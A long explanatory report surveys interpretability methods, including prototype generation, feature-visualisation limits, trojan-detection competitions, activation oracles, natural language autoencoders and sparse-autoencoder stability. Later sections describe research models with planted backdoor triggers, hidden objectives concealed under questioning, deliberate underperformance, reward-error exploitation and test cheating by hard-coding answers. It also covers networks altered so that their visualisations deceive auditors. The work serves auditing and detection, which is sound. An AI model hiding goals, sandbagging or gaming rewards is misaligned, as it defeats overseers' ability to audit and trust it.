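The program begins with a random image and adjusts it until the logits for all classes are roughly equal, so that the search starts without favouring any class. It then changes the pixels directly, over 512 steps, to reduce a combination of two losses. The class loss is −h_c(x), which falls as the logit for class c rises. The high-frequency loss penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. During the search, the program also randomly scales the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotates it by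 any angle and shifts it by up to half its width or height.

A prototype's internal activations are supposed to be natural, but neither loss measures this. Tagade and Rumbelow instead considered it when choosing the transformations. They tried 125 combinations of settings on the goldfish class of ResNet-18, another convolutional network, and kept the one whose prototype best matched the average activations for 100 real goldfish photographs. So although making a prototype requires no data, tuning the method did. The five best combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564 even though their maximum rotations ranged from 30 to 180 degrees, so there was little reason to prefer one of them on this measure. Comparing activations is less subjective than judging the pictures by eye, but it doesn't provide the theoretical motivation that the company wanted for every hyperparameter.

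For the main test, they made prototypes for 11 randomly chosen classes in each network and compared them with 100 photographs per class. They measured closeness to the class average using Spearman correlation and L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences between activations.

| Closeness to the average activations of the class | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the prototype is closer than photographs, by L1 distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
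| Layers where it is closer, by Spearman correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
| Mean Spearman correlation of prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Same for photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same for photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The improvement on the 2017 method looks large. For three example classes in ResNet-18, the prototypes averaged between 0.53 and 0.61, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for images made by the older method. InceptionV1 is a useful check because the transformations had been tuned only on ResNet-18.

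The test does not show that the prototypes are better examples of a class than real photographs. The definition compares a prototype with every individual photograph, but the test compared it with photographs on average, and even by that standard the prototype failed in many layers. Comparison with an average also favours the prototype, because each photograph's background and pose take it away from the average. An image without such details can come closer even if it lacks something the network uses. Geirhos and colleagues had avoided this problem by comparing individual images with one another.

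### What the highest-scoring image leaves open

Even an image that a network processes much as it would a photograph may reveal little about its outputs for other images. Suppose a malignancy score depends only on the amount of ink on a slide, x₁, and how abnormal the cell nuclei are, x₂, both measured from 0 to 1. One network computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both score highest on an ink-covered slide with abnormal nuclei and lowest on a clean slide with normal nuclei, so a perfect visualisation tool would return the same two images for both. Yet a healthy slide covered in ink scores 0.9 with the first network and 0.1 with the second.

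Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is very general. In their theorem, a user receives the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs of a function f, together with those outputs, and applies some rule D to predict f everywhere else. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the two outputs is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks, no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever the rule and the network f, there is another network f′ with the same visualisation Φ for which

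‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

The left-hand side is the rule's largest error over all inputs. The theorem also holds for piecewise linear functions and monotonically increasing functions. A second theorem shows that the user can't reliably tell even whether the output for a new input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Reliable prediction is possible if the user already knows that the function is constant or a linear function of one variable, but an engine for unknown models can't make such assumptions.

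Like the theorem about attributions, this result covers the worst case. The counterexamples are simple functions, so it is harder to dismiss them as functions that training would never produce, but Geirhos and colleagues do not determine how often trained networks resemble them.

Tagade and Rumbelow replied that every evaluation method has this weakness, since two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. They argued that feature visualisation should therefore complement quantitative tests rather than replace them. The comparison is fair, but the weakness is more serious for feature visualisation. If future slides come from the same source as the test slides, a sufficiently large test set can be used to estimate how often the network will be wrong. A prototype cannot be used this way because it is a single extreme image found by a search.

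Greater path similarity doesn't remove the limit set by the theorem either. Even if the ink-covered malignant slide in the example were a real slide with entirely natural activations, it would not distinguish the two networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar limitation of their own check. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit that responds only to grass might produce a visualisation of realistic cows on grass. The image would pass the check, but a user would probably think that the unit detects cows.

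Their remaining objection concerns deliberate deception. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while it handles ordinary photographs almost exactly as before. In one demonstration, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A company under examination could therefore mislead a regulator who relied on such images. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they had not addressed this. Their reply answers the objection about internal activations reasonably well, for two networks, but does not answer the other two objections.

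### From a prototype to a prediction

A method without guarantees may still be useful if its images suggest faults that turn out to be real. Tagade and Rumbelow noticed a prominent light-skinned face in ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" and predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people. They tested this on internet photographs of people in gowns, 50 for each group. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent for darker-skinned people. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap of that size nearly one time in five, so the test supports the prediction only weakly. They also found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training photographs.

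Their other prediction came from the face being much fainter in the prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, than in the one for "academic gown". This suggested that adding a face to a picture of a cap would push the network towards "academic gown". The network correctly classified 92.3 per cent of caps without faces and 70.5 per cent of caps with faces. The average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of the pictures contained a gown. In both cases the prototype supplied a hypothesis, but testing it still required photographs. This fits the recommendation of Geirhos and colleagues to use visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation.

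If photographs are available, they may explain a model better than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate one internal part of InceptionV1 and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic; guessing would give 50 per cent. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one strongly activating image for reference, they were right 73 per cent of the time with a photograph and 65 per cent with a synthetic image. People familiar with such networks did no better than lay people.

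These experiments used the 2017 method on intermediate layers, so they don't measure how well people would do with Leap Labs' class prototypes. The task was also easier than predicting behaviour on ordinary photographs, because the new photographs all produced either very high or very low activation. Still, the synthetic images clearly helped, and a simple search through a photograph collection helped more. Geirhos and colleagues also quote a 2021 study that found no evidence that feature visualisations gave people a better causal understanding of units than simpler alternatives. Synthetic images do have one advantage, which is that they might contain something missing from every available photograph.

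### A competition with planted triggers

To test that advantage, researchers need a fault whose cause they already know. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest built around a network with deliberately planted faults, called trojans. A trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. For instance, a fork could make this network answer "cicada". The twelve public triggers included small patches, visual styles such as wood grain, and everyday objects.

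In the first challenge, entrants produced ten images or captions for each public trigger, and 100 crowd workers tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and the best earlier method had reached 49 per cent. RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, set a new record. Prototype Generation also took part but scored lower. Visual styles remained hard to identify with every method.

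In the second challenge, the entrants themselves had to name four secret triggers by any means they liked.

| Entry | Secret triggers named | Models used besides the tampered network |
|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 | An untampered network, a model linking images to text, a language model |
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 of 4 | An untampered network, an image generator |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 | None |
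| FEUD | 3 of 4 | A model linking images to text, an image generator |

A fifth entry, using an earlier method called SNAFUE, identified one trigger. Prototype Generation identified the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree. Four triggers are too few for a firm ranking, but three out of four is a good result for a method that used no other models. Both entries with a perfect score compared the tampered network with a clean one, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model often would not have.

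However, this was a modified version of Prototype Generation. Tagade and Rumbelow explained in the competition report that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, such as the triggers, behind the stronger features the network had learned for the class. They instead used an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. They also added a reward for varied images of the same class. The ordinary features still often dominated. Tagade and Rumbelow expected reliable detection to need larger batches of images and careful tuning of the reward for variety, which they thought might make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale.

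This is a serious limitation for safety work. A rare and dangerous response may contribute much less to a class's highest score than ordinary features do, so the standard prototype could look harmless. In the competition, entrants at least knew that something had been planted and which class it affected.

### How general is the method?

Tagade and Rumbelow call their method model-agnostic, but it relies on gradients, so the label fits only in the wide sense. The method also needs an input that can change gradually. The program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't move gradually from "malignant" to another word, so a text model would need a different kind of search.

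Other parts of the method particularly suit images. The high-frequency loss assumes that neighbouring values should be similar, but neighbouring columns in a table might hold a patient's age and postcode. The random transformations assume that position and orientation don't matter. In the documentation for its library, leap-ie, Leap Labs suggests switching them off for brain scans, where a feature's location matters. The 2023 paper promised to extend the method to tables and language, but the library's last release still accepted only image classifiers. The published test covered two image classifiers, both convolutional.

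There is also no published evidence that different starting images lead to the same prototype. Tagade and Rumbelow began each search from a random image but didn't report repeating it from several and comparing the results. Balancing the logits before the search removes an initial preference for one class, but many different images can have balanced logits, so the starting point can still vary. The random transformations are another source of variation. Leap Labs says its version of the balancing step ensures that the starting image does not bias the prototypes, but its library leaves this step off by default. The library also has an experimental setting that pushes several prototypes of one class apart, which suggests that a class can have more than one.

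### Borrowing an image generator

More recent methods replace the search over pixels with a search over the inputs of an image generator. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, adjust text prompts until a generator produces images that strongly activate a classifier, and then have a language model describe the patterns and biases. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, look for images that isolate one internal channel, a set of activations that records the same feature at each position in the image. They measure this by purity,

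purity = Z_c / ‖Z‖

where Z is the list of all channels' activations at the position where channel c is most active. If there were only two channels, with activations 4 and 3, the purity of the first would be 4/5, or 0.8.

For each channel, ProDG tries the names of the classifier's classes as prompts and starts with the one that produces the purest image. It then alternates between adjusting the prompts and mixing the channels into new combinations that give purer images. A compensating change in the classifier's last layer keeps every prediction the same. Borycki and colleagues present this as a guarantee of faithfulness, but it guarantees only that the predictions don't change. The images could still be poor guides to what the channels respond to, especially as ProDG selects the combinations to suit images that the generator can make.

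ProDG has been tested on more kinds of network than Prototype Generation has, including the transformer Swin. In a user study, participants had to distinguish explanations based on relevant classes from explanations based on random classes. They were right 73 per cent of the time with ProDG, and 57 and 59 per cent with two methods that take their prototypes from real images. This shows that people could recognise the right class from the pictures, but they might do so even if the classifier relied on something else in the image.

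The generator makes the pictures much more realistic, but it also limits what they can show. Tagade and Rumbelow explained in the competition report that they had avoided generators because a sensible-looking image may not represent what the model has learned. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when a feature is unlike anything the generator was trained on, and that specialised fields need a specialised generator. A hospital would therefore need a generator trained on biopsy slides to explain the slide network, and somebody would have to supply those slides.

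## How does a tool turn its findings into words?

With attribution maps and prototypes, the user has to put the finding into words. A tool can do this easily when the input is a table, because the columns already have names that it can use in if-then patterns. The internal features of an image network have no names. Tools that describe such features use a language model in one of three ways. The language model may label a feature from examples of inputs that activate it, run experiments on the network as an agent, or be trained to take activations as input and describe them.

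### Labels from examples

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023 to label neurons, the single units of a network. GPT-4 read text that strongly activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then simulated the neuron by predicting its activations from the explanation.

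Many later tools label the features of sparse autoencoders in the same way but replace simulation with an easier test called detection. A scoring model receives the label and M new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula used in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders:

score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

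Here yₘ is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the prediction. The score is the share of correct predictions.

A feature's label depends on which passages the labelling model reads. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each label from the ten passages with the highest activations, and the test used only ten more. But the strongest activations may show just one of a feature's uses. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) therefore gave the labelling model 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also sampled several levels, and tested each label on up to 50 passages that activated the feature, 50 random passages that didn't, and 50 harder ones that activated only a similar feature. Two language models from different companies wrote the labels,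 and each tested the other's.

Labelling also works for image networks, but the language model may not be given the images. In an example from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it receives captions of image patches, each with the feature's activation. If the captions describe the grass in a patch but omit a slight blur, the language model cannot determine that the feature responds to blur.

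### Scoring one label

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" still got a high score under the 2023 method. To see how this can happen with detection, suppose we test three labels on 50 passages that activate the feature, 30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "can't stop". We add either 50 random passages that don't activate it, one of which contains "stop", or 50 near misses such as "bus stop".

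| Label | Firing passages it identifies | Score with random silent passages | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 50 of 50 | 99% | 50% |
| "don't stop" | 30 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% |

The label that is far too broad scores higher than the one that misses two fifths of the cases when the silent passages are random, but lower when they are near misses. The broad label would do even worse in ordinary text, where silent passages greatly outnumber firing ones. If nine in ten uses of "stop" follow some other word, nine in ten of the broad label's predicted activations will be wrong.

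Even the third label describes only when the feature fires. It would score 100 per cent whether the feature made the word "now" more likely to come next or had no effect on the output. Only a causal test can show which is true. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* runs one separately from the scoring, ranking features by how much damage setting them to zero causes. Labels can also score highly on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

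A scorer can sometimes do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored results from fuzzing, a test that marks some tokens (words or parts of words) in each passage and asks a language model whether the marks fit the label. For 500 features of the language model GPT-2 small, the software had cropped 91.3 per cent of the passages where the feature fired so that the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring and 0.5 for guessing.

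This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, but the test can't rule it out. Chen also cut passages from natural text at random positions, which removes the clue. One scorer's predictions then correlated at 0.331 with the true activations across 49 features, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. The labels carried information, but that correlation accounts for only about a ninth of the variation.

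### Agents that run experiments

A labelling model has to work with the examples it receives, while an agent can make its own. MAIA, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2024, is a vision-language model that investigates the units of an image network by writing and running short programs. To examine a unit in the slide network, such an agent would retrieve the slides that activate the unit most and might propose that the unit responds to ink. It would then have an image generator remove the ink from one slide and add ink to another, measure the activations again and revise the proposal if they didn't change as expected. Like "bus stop", these edited slides are near misses chosen to distinguish between hypotheses.

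This works only if the agent is a capable model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o on neurons from two image networks, and had to repeat the experiment for about 30 neurons because the first run produced no description. Three openly available models failed in the same role. They wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time.

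To check an agent's descriptions, researchers need functions whose rules they already know. FIND, another MIT project, supplied a collection of them in 2023. Agents with only query access could often work out a function's general rule, but they tended to miss exceptions that applied to a small range of inputs. Better wording can't fix this weakness, which affects any tool with a limited number of queries.

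### Language models that read activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, is the task of answering questions about a language model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this for questions of many kinds. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain. The user runs the subject model on some text, records activations from one layer and writes a prompt that contains a placeholder for each of them, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

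h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation after its second layer, and v is the recorded activation. Rescaling v to the length of h lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

Training uses about a million examples for which the right answer is known from the text. In these examples, the oracle answers questions about the subject model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. Training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model.

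The hardest tests concerned information that was in the subject model's weights but not in its input. In one, the subject models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The gap was smaller on a task about hidden instructions, where the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method 52 per cent. The oracle matched or beat the best query-only method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. In the strongest query-only method, researchers had the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

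An oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that, without using anything the model has worked out. To prevent this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the tastes of fictional people and then gave them only a name, so the text did not contain the answer. Oracles for three open models recovered a person's favourite food, sport and so on about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. These oracles used information beyond the text, but most of their answers were wrong.

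Oracles also give vague answers, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers are too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame this partly on the training questions, many of which are hard to answer from activations and so reward guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that the text of the first half doesn't answer. This and other changes raised the average chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, but the new oracles still frequently made up details.

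The oracle's answers are more reliable when it is asked several times and most of its answers agree. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent of the kept words were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced one. Out of 1,000 cases, the user would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. An auditor who has to follow up every lead might well prefer the smaller set.

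### Explanations that rebuild the activation

Oracle training needs questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train on activations whose meaning nobody knows. They make two further copies of the subject model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs, z. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error

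‖h − R(z)‖²

A vague text is penalised here because it would fit many different activations. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. The published versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely harmed the reconstruction, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

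But the explanations often got details of the input wrong, and this became no rarer as training went on. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that contained nothing like it. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme or recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Invented statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, which a user can check against the text.

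Editing an explanation is a more direct check. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time. In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

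### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can plant a property in a model and test whether verbal explanations help someone find it. In one such test in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective. In another that year, query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Human teams can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They then trained the models further not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The agent questioned a model at length, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any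 guess was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
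| Replies from the target after a push towards honesty in its activations | 22.3% |

Tools with internal access, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, did worse than the best prompting tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and then received the milder training against disclosure. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

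Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Prompting with written openings worked just as well, at 15. In other cases the tool gave the agent useful words, but the agent failed to act on them. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the explanations were false.

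Natural language autoencoders came out three months after this benchmark, and Anthropic tested them in a different game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor had to find their common cause, which was that the model exploited known errors in the system that rewarded it during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

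This is an improvement over questioning, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The result also comes from only one target model and from the company that invented the method. When auditors could search the documents used to teach the model about the errors, they found the cause almost immediately, and the explanations added nothing.

The planted properties may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, while a property that develops during ordinary training might be more spread out.

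### Which internal states can a model put into words?

If a model uses information that has no verbal form, a tool built from copies of that model may miss it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) measured how much of its internal state a model can report. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's output at that point or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction in activation space for each token in the vocabulary.

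They then took the activation pattern for a concept, such as a particular sport, and split it into a part made from 16 of these word directions and a remainder. The word part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of an item from a category and name it, swapping in another item's word part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped instead. The word part is expected to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions that affect the output, but the other 93 per cent of the variance had strikingly little effect.

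A model can also use information without having it ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model chose an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. "Adjective" did appear among them, at three positions, when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

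These experiments concern the model's own reports, so they don't set a limit for a separately trained reader, which might learn to decode the remainder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave this question open for their method. They give the example of a model that can't describe its implanted trigger, although tools that examine the model's internals directly can detect the trigger.

### What a new architecture would require

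Labelling depends least on architecture because it needs only a set of inputs and a number for each, which need not come from an artificial network. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applied the method to neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. A computer model of each neuron picked out the images with the strongest and weakest responses, and a language model used their captions to write a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. For neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the hypotheses mentioned edges at particular angles, fineness of pattern and contrast, all of which neuroscientists already knew these neurons respond to.

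The cortex test worked with concepts that already have names. If the slide network has learned a tissue pattern that no pathologist has described, the labelling model will probably produce the nearest familiar phrase, which may score well if the pattern usually occurs alongside something familiar. The slides must also include examples with and without the pattern. Somebody must first choose which neurons or features to label, which usually requires internal access.

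An agent that only sends inputs and reads outputs can work on a new architecture without changes. Like ProDG, though, it would need a specialised image generator for slides.

Trained readers are the least portable. An oracle can examine versions of its subject model that have had further training, as the secret-word tests showed, but a different base model normally needs a new oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the subject at its own corresponding layer, so the two networks must match layer by layer. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a model of similar size, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors after the initial training on summaries. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a language model can learn to interpret another model's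 activations, but also that models explain their own computations better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. The slide network can't produce text, so a copy of it couldn't serve as its reader. A hospital would have to train a separate language model on the network's activations, paired with descriptions of the slides that produced them.

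## Does running the tool twice give the same answer?

Before a language model can label a feature, another tool, usually a sparse autoencoder, has to find it. The autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so retraining it on the same network with a new random seed can produce a different list of features, and the differences can persist with further training. LIME and sampled Shapley values also change between runs, but with fixed settings they estimate a fixed quantity, so more samples bring the runs closer together.

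### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc belongs to one feature and measures how far h points in one direction. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that an active feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ, and these columns make up the dictionary. The two b terms are constant offsets.

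Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

averaged over a large number of activations. This adds the sparsity loss R(z), with strength α, to the reconstruction loss. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and R(z) is the sum of the coefficients. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest coefficients and discards the rest, so it doesn't need R(z).

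The order of the features is arbitrary. If we swap rows 5 and 9 of W_enc, along with their offsets, and columns 5 and 9 of W_dec, every reconstruction stays the same and only the numbering changes. Two runs could therefore learn identical features and still look completely different to someone who matched features by number.

### Matching two dictionaries

Researchers instead pair up features by direction, using cosine similarity:

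cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two runs, A and B, each learn three features with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both A2 and A3 are closest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.00. (Giving B1 to A2 would leave A3 with B3 and lower the total to 1.85.) Researchers commonly treat a pair as the same feature if its cosine is at least 0.7. By that rule the runs share two of the three features, but they would share all three if each feature could take its nearest counterpart. In real dictionaries, however, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that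 the two ways of matching gave almost the same set of matched features.

The threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. But directions that meet it can still be 46 degrees apart. If all activations share a large average component, any directions that stay close to the data will also have high cosines, whatever features they represent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped a language model's activations into clusters and found a mean cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation.

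### Same network, same data, new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder row and its decoder column both matched the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features met this test. The figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

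The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more features to be active at once, and rose with longer training. They also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the others. This share fell more slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that eventually reaches zero. A user who keeps rerunning the tool to collect every feature may therefore keep finding new ones.

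The type of autoencoder matters too, but researchers disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones, while Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung note this conflict and mention one possible cause, that the autoencoders differed in how many of their features were dead (never activated).

Features without a counterpart can be easy to label. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a poor label about single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples for their contrast, and features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average. Still, a researcher who saw only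 the first run could not have told from the label that this feature was missing from the second.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These results look better than those for Pythia partly because the test ignored the encoder and the dictionary was half the size.

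The stable features carried most of the useful information. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and fed the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones were less active. Even so, removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's prediction of the next token, while removing stable ones did much more harm. Unstable features often responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor", while one stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

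This is reassuring for someone who wants to know how a model usually works, but less so for someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour, because a feature that rarely activates contributes little to any average, even if it matters a lot when it does.

Unstable features are not just noise, because two runs can find the same plane but use different bases for it. A basis is a set of directions from which one can build every point in the plane. Suppose one run describes positions in a flat field by the directions east and north, and another by north-east and north-west. A point one metre east and three metres north of the centre has the coefficients 1 and 3 in the first description, and about 2.83 and 1.41 in the second. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. If k is 2, a TopK autoencoder has the same loss for both, so which one it learns depends on where training started.

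In this picture each direction is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.71, so the features would barely count as matches. With one more dimension they might not match, because two sets of three perpendicular directions can describe the same space without any cosine between them exceeding 0.67.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of each run lay mostly in a limited subspace of the activation space, and the main directions of one run's subspace also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. To check that shared subspaces can cause instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

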